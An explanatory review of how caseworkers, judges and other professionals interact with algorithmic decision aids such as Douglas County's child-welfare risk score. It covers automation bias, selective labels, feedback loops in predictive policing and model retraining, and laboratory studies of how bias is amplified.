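# How professionals and AI decision aids influence each other in high-stakes casework and risk assessment

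## Decision aids, the people who use them, and three kinds of feedback

A decision aid is software that gives a professional a score, recommendation, alert or summary but leaves the final decision to them. Child protection workers use decision aids to choose which reports of abuse to investigate, judges to decide whom to release before trial, benefits officers to pick claims for checking, and clinicians to read scans. The aid and the people who use it influence each other over time. Staff learn when to rely on the aid, developers use records of staff decisions to build the next version, and managers change the rules for both the staff and the aid. Researchers in psychology, economics, public administration and law study whether these influences correct errors or let them grow.

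### One report to a hotline

Someone in Douglas County, Colorado, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, reported suspected physical abuse of a child with lacerations. The report left out much that a caseworker would want to know. The case comes from *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), in which Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 staff meetings covering 207 such reports.

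*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account, describes how a call leads to a decision. Most reports arrive by telephone, about half of them from police and schools. Overnight, a state database matches the people named in the report to their earlier records. The score is therefore not available until the next day, and staff handle urgent calls without one. In the morning, a team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers decides whether to screen the report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation).

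The team reads the family's history with child protection and the courts, then the new report, and then discusses the case. The review takes about twelve minutes on average. The team looks at the score, a number from 1 to 20, only after reaching a preliminary decision. During the period the transcripts cover, the county was running a randomised trial, so only some teams could see the score.

The score ranks children by their predicted chance of removal from home within two years. The developers fitted a regression to 460 items of data on the people named in a report, such as their ages, earlier reports about them and the welfare benefits they had received. They then divided the predictions for the Denver area into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means the top 5 percent. At the time of the transcripts, a child with a 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal, and a child with a score below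 9 had less than a 5 percent chance. The calculation includes how many people the caller named and in what roles, but not what the caller described, so the lacerations could not affect the score.

The team first decided to screen this report out. Then it saw the score of 16, which was higher than the scores of about three quarters of the cases in the developers' data. One caseworker reopened the discussion, saying that the marks might have come from scratching but that nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only one other report where a high score changed the decision, and the transcripts cannot show whether either change was right.

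*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States, where a screening team can close a report on a child, send it to an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. A supervisor then approves the decision, and closing a report on a child under six requires a second supervisor's review. Whatever the decision, it goes into the state's case system. If a formal investigation finds the allegation founded, the county usually enters the case on a state registry, which can bar the perpetrator from certain jobs.

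A bail hearing has a similar structure. A judge, usually alone, decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new offence. The court learns whether a released defendant comes back, but not whether a jailed one would have. With the hotline, an agency learns what an investigator would see in a home only if it sends one. In both settings, an outcome is observable only for cases in which someone made a particular decision, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels.

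### Scores, recommendations and defaults

A recommendation, unlike a score, proposes an action. The aid usually produces it by applying a policy threshold to the score, for example "investigate at 15 or above". Douglas County set no such threshold, and its trainers told staff that they could screen out cases with high scores and screen in cases with low ones. Staff had to work out for themselves what a mid-range score meant, and some gave up trying. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

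A default is what happens when nobody intervenes. Suppose the county opened an investigation into every report scoring 15 or above unless a supervisor cancelled it. The software would be the same, but the team would now have to act to stop its output from taking effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, compares the person in this arrangement to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs without it. It contrasts the switch with a gate, which the process has to pass through.

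These differences affect what researchers can count. An override is a decision that departs from the aid's recommendation, so strictly speaking, a team that receives only a score cannot override it. Override figures can be interpreted only alongside the threshold that produced the recommendation.

### How people respond to the output

The table sets out the main terms, with examples adapted from the Douglas County case. The details in the examples are invented, except for the lacerations and the score of 16.

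| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A decision that departs from the aid's recommendation | County policy recommends investigation at 15 or above; the team closes the report anyway |
| Automation bias: wrong advice | Following a wrong output when one's own check would have caught the error | The 16 rests on another family's history; the team investigates without opening the file |
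| Automation bias: missed problem | Missing what the aid failed to flag when one's own check would have caught it | The score is a 2, and nobody reads as far as the lacerations |
| Confirmation effect | Giving an output more weight because it agrees with what one already believes | The team already wants to close the report, sees a 2 and takes the question as settled |
| Selective adherence | Following advice more often when it matches a stereotype about the person | The team acts on a 16 for a mother on benefits and explains away a 16 for a surgeon |
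| Algorithm aversion | Giving an aid less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err | A badly injured child scored 3 last month, so the team ignores the 16 |

Automation bias is hard to establish because a team that agrees with a wrong score may have made the same mistake independently. An observer needs some evidence that the same people would have caught the error without the aid.

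When people see the output also matters, and Douglas County's staff and developers debated this before the launch. Showing the score first might save time and reduce confirmation bias, because the team would not yet have a view to defend. But staff might then see a high number and screen the report in without further thought. After a four-week trial of both orders, the county put the score last. The team now forms its first judgement without the score's influence, but may then take the score as confirmation of that judgement. The transcripts fit this. Eiermann and colleagues saw no caseworker question a score that agreed with the team's view, while scores that disagreed set off long discussions of the tool's faults.

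In those discussions, the caseworkers complained that the tool had no information on the current injury or on recent events in the family, and they were plainly right about the injury. People who have relevant facts that the aid lacks should sometimes depart from it, so it would be premature to call the discussions algorithm aversion. The transcripts cannot show which departures were sound, because that would require knowing what later happened to the children.

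### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Research on automation bias began in aviation. The industry had automated navigation, fuel planning and fault detection to reduce pilot error, and psychologists suspected that the equipment introduced new errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and distinguished omission errors (missing a problem that the aid did not report) from commission errors (following a wrong instruction). In a related project for NASA, Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students fly a simulator through 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid, which failed to report six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also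 followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. In a second experiment, adding another crew member reduced neither kind of error, which suggests that agencies should not count on a team to prevent them.

The participants were students pressing buttons, and they had a gauge that always showed the right answer, which a screening team does not have. The simulator study shows that the bias exists and how to measure it, but it does not show how often it affects caseworkers.

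### Three kinds of feedback

So far we have considered each decision separately. But professionals use an aid on many cases, and each use can affect the next in three ways.

User feedback is the change in a professional's reliance, judgement or skill that comes from using an aid repeatedly. At the hotline, it starts when the team uncovers the score. Some Douglas County caseworkers made a game of guessing the score first. They came to expect high scores for families with long histories, which was reasonable. Some also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. People can therefore learn wrong lessons from an aid as well as right ones. Caseworkers may also learn slowly because the county drew its teams from about 40 people and changed them daily.

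Two comparisons measure user feedback. The habituation effect is the difference between decisions people make with an aid after long use and decisions they make when they first use it. The skill effect is the difference between unaided decisions after long use and unaided decisions by people who never had the aid. If the Douglas County tool went offline for a week, the skill effect would show in the decisions the teams made without it.

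Data feedback is the return of past decisions to the aid, either as inputs to later scores or as training examples. A decision can become an input as soon as the team records it. The tool's predictors include counts of earlier reports that staff screened in and screened out over the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, so the decision on the lacerations will count toward the next score if anyone calls about this family again. Feedback through training is slower. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, describes giving its screening tool information on which children the agency later removed or investigated, and the tool derives its probabilities from those outcomes. But removal is the agency's own action, so if a score makes an investigator more suspicious and the investigator then removes the child, the removal will look like a correct prediction.

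Douglas County did not show investigators the score, partly to protect their clinical judgement. This also weakens that path. It is less clear whether the county's own past decisions shaped its first model. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the model, list Douglas among the eleven counties in the data, but Eiermann and colleagues write that the training data excluded it. The list is more direct evidence because it comes from the developers.

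Organisational feedback occurs when an organisation changes its rules, thresholds, staffing or the aid itself in response to how staff have used the aid. The people who make these changes are often not those who decide cases. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes practical decision-makers, such as the screening team, from strategic ones, who oversee how an agency develops and deploys a system. In Douglas County, this feedback would start with a plan for managers to review high-scoring reports that a team wanted to close. A rule like that can give a score more influence than anyone intended. In one of the transcripts, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to screen out "because of the score". Agencies also alter the software. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) record in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*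 that the developers of the better-known tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, revised its predictors and modelling method, and that the county revised its policies on use.

### When an error compounds

An error compounds when one wrong decision makes the next one worse. Many wrong decisions can share a cause without compounding. For example, a model that underrates the danger to infants may do so to the same degree every day. Harm adds up even though each decision is no worse than the last.

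An error compounds only if three conditions hold. The first decision must be wrong by some standard other than the aid's output or the agency's own later action. The error must change something that carries forward: a person's reliance on the aid, an entry in the data or a rule. Later decisions must then be worse than they would have been without that change. Suppose the lacerations did come from scratching and the investigation was needless. The county records a report screened in, the next call about the family scores 18 instead of 16, and the team investigates a complaint that it would otherwise have closed. To test this, someone could recalculate the second score without the first entry and ask a comparable team to decide on it. If the score stays at 18, or the team would have investigated anyway, the first error did not compound through the data. Whether such effects die out or grow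 over many rounds depends on their size at each step, which formal models of repeated use express in equations.

User feedback is a change in how people respond to scores. The Douglas County transcripts record caseworkers' responses, but they cannot show whether an individual's responses changed between meetings. The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting, but could not follow a caseworker from one meeting to the next.

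### The objection to "human in the loop"

Agencies and vendors often describe a professional with a decision aid as a "human in the loop", but Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the decision systems now in use mostly contain no loop. The phrase comes from the control of machines. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which a computer runs a physical process while operators receive information from it and reprogram it from time to time. The operators can see the result and correct it. In a decision system, Wilson and colleagues argue, information comes from many places and a decision goes out, but no routine path brings the result back to where the information came from. Often a person is only placed at the end of the process. Because keeping someone "in the loop" ordinarily means keeping them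 informed, the phrase helps to hide the lack of control. Wilson and colleagues call this use of the phrase humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) propose a milder correction. They would rename many "human-in-the-loop" systems "AI-in-the-loop", because the human is in control and the AI plays a supporting role. The new name suits Douglas County, where the score comes after the team's decision. Wilson and colleagues also resist such reversals, because the reversed phrase still implies a circuit.

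Their objection seems right for a single case but goes too far over a longer period. The screening team hands the child with the lacerations to an investigator, and the county tries to choose one who did not sit on that team, so the people who weighed the score are generally not the ones who find out what was happening in the home. Over time, though, decisions become counts in a family's history and examples for the next model. The caseworker can't see or control this process. In Douglas County, the developers monitored it with automated alerts for drift in the data and a quarterly check of how well the scores still predicted removals.

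## Formal models of how errors compound

Most formal models of compounding errors cover either user feedback or data feedback, but not both. Statisticians who study user feedback usually treat the aid as fixed and model how its users change, while computer scientists who study data feedback model changes in the aid and say little about its users.

### Four effects of using an aid for a long time

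*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects of an aid on the people who use it. Each effect compares two groups of professionals at the same moment. As an invented example, suppose an agency introduced an aid a year ago and now counts correct decisions per 100 cases. Caseworkers who have never had the aid get 80 right, and those who see it for the first time today get 86. Those who have used it all year get 82, and those who used it all year but lost it this morning get 76. These figures are enough to calculate all four effects.

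| Effect | Comparison | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never having the aid | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 82 − 86 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against never having the aid | 82 − 80 = +2 |
| Skill | Withdrawal after long use against never having the aid | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the 86 cancels out. The skill effect is not part of that sum, because it concerns decisions people make without the aid.

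Researchers who compared only the year-long users with the people who never had the aid would report +2 and conclude that it helps a little. They would miss that two thirds of the original benefit has gone, and that an outage would leave the agency worse off than if it had never bought the software. Another agency could arrive at the same +2 from an immediate effect of −2 and a habituation effect of +4, because its staff took a while to learn the tool. Wang and Baiocchi would advise that second agency to train people before they use the aid on real cases. For the first agency, they suggest refresher training, or showing the aid only where it is likely to help. They also recommend interviews, because the signs alone don't show why a benefit faded. A −4 can come from staff who follow all of the aid's advice or from staff who ignore all of it.

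The agency has to compare groups at the same date. If it compared this year's decisions with last year's, it could not separate the effect of habituation from that of other changes, such as more experienced staff or harder cases.

Few researchers have made these comparisons. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids, published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. The median participant made 28 decisions, which a screening team might get through in a few days. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI tool did the search and screening, and one person checked the data it extracted, correcting 36 entries on the item about repeated use.

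### Three ways reliance can drift

Wang and Baiocchi also define three simple patterns for how a professional's chance of agreeing with the aid changes. In each, the chance starts at the share of cases in which the professional would have agreed without it. Seeing the aid shifts that chance immediately, and past exposure shifts it further.

In the pattern called growing automation bias, each use of the aid makes people more likely to agree with it. With alert fatigue, each wrong recommendation makes them less likely to agree with later ones, even those that are right. With gradual calibration, people learn to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so they agree more often when the aid is right and less often when it is wrong.

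Under the equations for the automation bias pattern, growing agreement with the aid improves decisions whenever the aid is right more than half the time, although the word "bias" suggests the opposite. Suppose the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and staff agree with it 70 percent of the time, whether or not it is right. They make 62 correct decisions, 56 by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. If agreement rises to 90 percent, they make 74. This result assumes that people agree equally often with right and wrong advice, which means that their own checking does not help them tell the two apart.

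Without that assumption, growing agreement can do harm. Suppose the caseworkers from the table use the same aid. At first they follow 76 of the 80 right recommendations and catch 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for 86 correct decisions. After a year they follow all 80 right recommendations but catch only 2 wrong ones, for 82 correct decisions. They agree with the aid more often but do worse, because they follow 4 more right recommendations and catch 8 fewer wrong ones. This second case fits automation bias as defined earlier. Agreement rises in both cases, so a rising agreement rate can't be used to tell them apart.

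In Wang and Baiocchi's model, alert fatigue does the most long-run damage when the aid is right 75 percent of the time. People have no reason to stop listening to an aid that is never wrong, and they lose nothing by ignoring one that is no better than chance. The pattern holds only if people find out quickly that a recommendation was wrong. A clinician may learn this from a test result the same afternoon, but a hotline team that closes a report often never learns it.

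These equations also show a weakness in a common type of trial. In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person handled some cases with the aid and others without it. If half the cases come with the aid, people build up only half the exposure they would have in full use. Under the automation bias pattern, such a trial eventually detects half of the drift. Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering when people gain and lose the aid, so that researchers can separate the four effects.

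All three patterns assume no skill effect, so none of them could produce the 76 in the table. The analysis also assumes that nobody updates the aid during the trial and that one person's use of it does not affect a colleague's decisions. The last assumption fails when teams discuss cases together, as in Douglas County.

### Five routes from a decision back to the aid

When developers update the aid using the agency's records, past decisions can change it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) examined 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops into five types in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Their examples come mostly from lending, college admissions, policing and recommender systems. The hotline examples in the table are hypothetical.

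| Type of feedback | What the decision changes | Example at a child protection hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the agency | A school whose reports the county keeps closing stops calling |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | An investigation leads to help with childcare, and the child becomes safer |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Screening in a report adds one to a count in the family's history |
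| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The county learns what was happening only in homes that it visited |
| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone records it | A high score makes an investigator more likely to remove the child |

Several of these types of feedback loop can operate on one case. Screening in the report about the lacerations added to the family's counts and made possible a finding that Douglas County would not otherwise have had. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a later review, uses the same five types but concentrates on model feedback, because methods for correcting one type are hard to compare with methods for another.

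Feedback can also correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform that initially underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation gave the platform accurate new data on what people clicked, and the underestimate disappeared over 50,000 steps. But in another simulation, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and new arrivals tended to resemble those who had stayed. One group then shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

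Which of these results occurs depends on whether the information fed back describes the world or the agency's own conduct. At a hotline, a record that an investigator visited a family and found nothing wrong could lower a mistakenly high score, but a count of investigations alone rises whatever the investigator finds.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels belong to the model route. They are gaps in the data that arise because an outcome can be observed only after a particular decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how, in bail cases, a judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. The gaps therefore depend partly on what the judge thought of the defendant and partly on whether the defendant had money.

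The size of the resulting error depends on what information the decision-maker had that the model lacks. Suppose 100 families look identical in the records that an aid uses. The hotline team hears the calls and screens in the 40 that sound serious. Investigators remove a child in 20 of those cases. If the county had investigated the other 60, it would have removed a child in 6, so the true removal rate for these families is 26 percent. Developers who train a model only on the 40 investigated cases will get an estimate of 50 percent, and developers who also include the other 60 as safe will get 20 percent. The first estimate is too high and the second is too low, but the county cannot tell by how much from its records because it never investigated those 60 families.

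The same gap affects tests of a new aid, because the test cases come from the decisions the aid is meant to improve. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the core problem in evaluating such systems. If a new aid would have flagged one of the 60 closed reports, there is no outcome to check that flag against.

*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers one partial solution for decisions to send children home from care. It recommends using only the histories of children who did go home, so that the model estimates the risk of a return to care if the agency reunites the family. This makes the meaning of the estimate clear, but it doesn't supply outcomes for the kinds of children whom the agency never sends home.

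*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on differences between decision-makers. If chance largely decides who handles a case, a defendant jailed by one judge may resemble a defendant released by a more lenient judge, and the released defendant's outcome is some evidence of what the jailed one would have done if released. Douglas County's daily changes of team might allow a similar comparison, but not for any kind of report that every team would close, since no similar report would stay open for comparison.

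*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that an agency sees placement in foster care only for reports that it screened in. Even complete data on placements would record the agency's own actions, so a model that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the placements that should not have happened.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

The best-known proof that data feedback can run away comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which models one officer patrolling two neighbourhoods. An urn holds red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of how crime is split between the neighbourhoods,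 and the aim is to send patrols in proportion to the true crime rates.

If both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the balls at the start and on luck in the early draws. Further patrols do not correct it towards an even split. If an officer instead has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to one neighbourhood and an 11 percent chance in the other, then in the long run the system sends all the patrols to the second, with probability 1. More visits produce more recorded crime, which leads to more visits, until the neighbourhood with the lower rate no longer appears in new records.

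Ensign and colleagues repeated this with data from Oakland, California. They used past incident counts of 609 and 379 for two districts, and estimated daily drug crimes of 3.69 and 2.82. Patrols in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7 percent of their time in the first district, but in the urn model they ended up there all the time. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial system for directing patrols, its predictions swung widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right share.

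Most police data also include crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where the officer was. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the feedback without removing it. With the 10 and 11 percent rates, and equal weight on reported and discovered crime, their formula gives the second neighbourhood about 53.6 percent of patrols, roughly one percentage point more than the correct share of 52.4 percent. When police discovered every recorded crime, that neighbourhood ended up with all the patrols.

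That matters for child protection, because a hotline's cases begin with a call from outside. The team never sees a family that nobody reports, however high its score would be. An investigator's findings, though, resemble discovered crime, since they exist only where the county sent someone. The hotline is therefore closer to the mixed case than to the runaway one, as long as the calls don't depend on what the county has done before. But they may, because a teacher who knows that a family has been investigated might report a bruise she would otherwise have ignored.

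Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the police visit a neighbourhood on 90 percent of days, the operator should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there, so that the remaining records reflect the crime rate and not the patrol schedule. In their simulations, this brought the urn to the right shares, and PredPol's predictions came to fluctuate around them. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues regard both assumptions as generous and warn that the correction may fail if they do not hold. Reweighting also cannot recover the findings for a type of case that an agency never investigates.

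### Retraining on decisions that the aid influenced

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) claims that people working with a biased system adopt its biases and their decisions go into the training data for the next model, so each model is more biased than the last. Each step is plausible, but the steps alone don't guarantee that bias will grow. That depends on how faithfully a model reproduces its training data and how much new, independent information is added.

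Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, state those conditions for image and text models. Their simplest example is a set of photographs of women in hospitals. Two thirds are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If the set is doubled by adding pictures labeled this way, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 percent. A model that labels a random two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" keeps the share at 67 percent, although it gets more individual pictures wrong.

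From this they derive a limit on how much bias can grow. Let *d* be the largest gap between the bias in a model's output and the bias in its training data. If each round adds *m* new examples from people working independently and *k* from the model, the total increase in bias over any number of rounds is at most *d* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*. With a gap of 2 percentage points, bias can grow by at most 4 points if half the new examples are independent, and by at most 20 points if only one in ten is. With no independent examples, there is no limit on the increase.

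The bound is a worst case, and actual growth may be much smaller. It assumes that the mix of cases stays the same from round to round and that the gap does not widen as the dataset grows. Taori and Hashimoto tested it on images and text, and found that bias stayed stable in some settings and grew quickly in others. They did not study caseworkers, who take a model's label into account without simply copying it.

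Still, two features of the result apply to agencies. First, a threshold affects scores in the same way that the "most likely answer" rule affects photographs, so the aid recommends investigating a group every time even if its chance of removal is only slightly raised. Second, the bound shows the value of decisions that people make without seeing the aid. Douglas County's teams reached a preliminary view before they uncovered the score. A county that recorded such views would have labels that were partly independent of the aid, but not fully, because long use of the tool may have changed how people think before they look at it.

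In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) describe a cycle in which an organisation deploys a model, experts make decisions with its help, and those decisions train the next model. They assume that the organisation can't afford to find out the true answers, so it treats the experts' decisions as correct, and that each new model learns those decisions perfectly.

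The outcome then depends on what people add. Suppose the first model's answers are worth 70 on a scale where 100 is perfect. If experts improve them to 76, the next model starts at 76. If they improve that model's answers to 79, the one after starts at 79, and so on. If experts make the answers worse, each model starts lower than the one before. In both cases the process stops at a stable point, where the aided expert does exactly as well as the model. There may be several stable points, some far below the best possible result, and the quality of the first model can determine which one the organisation reaches.

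An organisation in this position cannot tell whether its decisions are getting better or worse. It judges its model by how closely it matches its experts' decisions, and that match becomes perfect at every stable point, good or bad. Douglas County's quarterly check of how well scores predicted removals has the same weakness, because a removal is also a decision. Sühr and colleagues suggest having outside experts verify some diagnoses or following up patients, which would provide a standard other than the organisation's own decisions.

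To test whether people improve or worsen a model's answers, the researchers asked 1,408 participants to solve packing puzzles with help from models of varying quality. Participants improved on the model's answer at many levels of model quality, though some submitted worse answers than the model's. From these results, the researchers calculated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 percent of the best possible score, but they did not run the retraining. Participants could also check their answers by adding up numbers, which caseworkers cannot do.

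### Both kinds of feedback in one calculation

A small illustration shows how reliance and retraining combine. It describes no real agency, and all of its numbers are invented. Suppose an aid has a flaw that leads a county to investigate one group of families more often than their circumstances justify. Call the unjustified part the excess, in percentage points. The flaw adds 2 points of excess every round, and some of the previous round's excess comes back through the data:

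next round's excess = 2 + *g* × this round's excess

Here *g* is the amplification through the data multiplied by the staff's reliance on the aid. With the amplification set at 1.2, 10 points of excess in this round's decisions become 12 points in the next version's recommendations. Reliance is the share of those points that staff carry into their own decisions. The table starts from a county with no excess.

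| Round | Excess if reliance is 0.2 | Excess if reliance is 0.5 | Excess if reliance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 29.0 |
| Long run | about 2.6 | 5 | Grows until something caps it |

When *g* is below 1, the excess settles at 2 / (1 − *g*). With reliance of 0.5, *g* is 0.6 and the excess settles at 5 points. With reliance of 0.9, *g* is 1.08, so the excess keeps growing, because each round carries over the previous excess, made 8% larger, and adds another 2 points. In practice, the growth would stop when the county ran out of investigators or families to investigate.

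The tipping point is a reliance of about 0.83, where *g* reaches 1. Staying below it can still produce a bad result, since with a reliance of 0.8 the process settles at 50 points. This process is linear and self-reinforcing, yet it settles whenever *g* is below 1. Pagan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that self-reinforcing feedback in linear systems is guaranteed to lead to instability. Their advice to ask where a system ends up, instead of whether its feedback is "positive" or "negative", fits the illustration well.

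If developers repaired the original flaw, it would no longer add the 2 points. With reliance of 0.5, an excess of 5 points would then shrink to 3, then to 1.8, and continue towards zero. With reliance of 0.9, the excess would keep growing because the data alone would sustain it, so the county would have to repair the records as well as the software.

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that amplification exceeds 1, meaning that errors come back from the data larger than they went in. Reliance can't exceed 1, so if amplification were 1 or less, the excess could not keep growing without limit unless reliance were complete. Thresholds and the "most likely answer" rule can each push amplification above 1, but the figure of 1.2 is not based on any measurement. The equation also assumes that developers train each version only on the latest round of data. If they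 kept older, cleaner records in the training data, the excess would return more slowly. Finally, the equation assumes that 10 points of excess have exactly five times the effect of 2 points.

Constant reliance is probably the least realistic assumption. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people mirrored a moderately biased system almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Such resistance would slow the growth of error in the third column of the table, though perhaps only at a late stage. Reliance could also rise or fall as staff get used to the aid. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over a year, a process that looked stable in its early rounds will cross the tipping point, and a short trial at the start would not have detected the problem. If staff lose interest in the aid, as case records from some tools suggest,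 the feedback weakens but the data remain uncorrected.

### When a recommendation makes disagreement costly

So far this section has treated reliance as a number without explaining it. The usual explanation is that people follow an aid because they believe it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) add a second reason: being wrong feels worse, or has worse consequences, when one has gone against a recommendation. If a judge releases a defendant against the software's advice and the defendant commits a crime, the judge may face a public outcry. The judge would be blamed less if the software had agreed with the release. Auditing people who depart from recommendations has a similar effect, as does the ordinary tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains.

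For a hotline, the model's safe action is investigating a report and the risky one is closing it. Suppose a needless investigation carries a loss of 1 and a missed case of abuse carries a loss of 9. A team that wants to minimize expected loss should investigate whenever it puts the risk of abuse above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. Now suppose the aid recommends investigation, and the team expects an additional personal loss of 10 if it closes the report and turns out to be wrong. Its threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9 + 10), or 5 percent. The team would now investigate a report it puts at 7 percent, which it would have closed without the recommendation.

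The 7 percent already includes whatever the team learned from the recommendation. The team investigates because wrongly closing the case against the aid's advice would be harder to defend, not because it misjudges the family or overrates the aid. Teaching staff about the aid's error rate would therefore do little to change this behaviour. An agency would have to change what happens to people who disagree with the aid and turn out to be wrong. The same effect can also lead teams to close more cases. If the aid recommends closing and a needless investigation against that advice carries an extra penalty of 1, the threshold for investigating rises from 10 to about 18 percent.

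McLaughlin and Spiess give a theoretical account of why a recommendation can act as a default even when the professional is free to reject it. They prove that the larger the extra penalty for departing from the recommendation, the more often professionals follow it and the worse the results are for the people the decisions concern. The results get worse because professionals stop acting on facts that the aid doesn't have.

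In their worked example, the decision-maker and the aid each have one piece of evidence, a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The aid recommends the safe action when its number is above one half. If both kinds of error are equally serious, a person working alone is wrong in 25 percent of cases, and a person who combines the recommendation sensibly with their own evidence is wrong in 12.5 percent. Someone who never takes the risky action against a safe recommendation is wrong in 18.75 percent. Someone who always follows the recommendation is wrong in 25 percent, the same as a person working alone, because they use only the aid's evidence instead of only their own. If their own evidence were better than the aid's, they would do better without the aid.

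The distortion is largest in uncertain cases. A caseworker who is sure what has happened to a child runs no risk of being wrong, so the extra penalty for error doesn't affect her. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that an aid should give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, and that designers should make a recommendation less often if people find it hard to reject. In the hotline example, designers would raise the score threshold for recommending investigation.

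McLaughlin and Spiess model a single decision, with no effect on later ones. Errors can compound through the case records. A team that investigates because it fears blame leaves the same entry as a team that is worried about the child. Developers who later train a model on those entries will count both as evidence that the aid was right to recommend investigation. If an agency sees high agreement with the aid and responds by requiring a supervisor's approval for every override, it makes disagreeing even harder.

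## Laboratory experiments on repeated use

The formal models assume that software can amplify a human bias and that people then adopt the amplified bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested both steps in experiments with 1,401 people recruited online. Other psychologists have taken a biased aid away to see whether people keep making its errors, or compared advice that fits a stereotype with advice that contradicts it.

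### A small bias passes through a model

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "sad" 50 percent of the time. The participants did so 53.08 percent of the time, mostly because of a stronger bias in the first block of trials that faded with practice.

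The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65.33 percent of new sets as "sad", a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the answers it was trained on. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was right 96 percent of the time and had almost no bias.

The bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with 3 percent switched to "sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they used random labels, 53 percent of which were "sad", it classified every set as "sad". Because the random labels were unrelated to the faces, the network followed the "most likely answer" rule that Taori and Hashimoto analysed. The participants' real answers, which were right 63 percent of the time, fell between these extremes.

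The earlier illustration used an invented amplification of 1.2. In the face experiment, amplification was about 5 when the network was trained on people's own answers and 1 when it was trained on nearly clean labels. If the same holds for casework, an agency whose teams often decide similar reports differently should expect more amplification than one whose teams are consistent. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal the amplification, since the network was right 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people it learned from.

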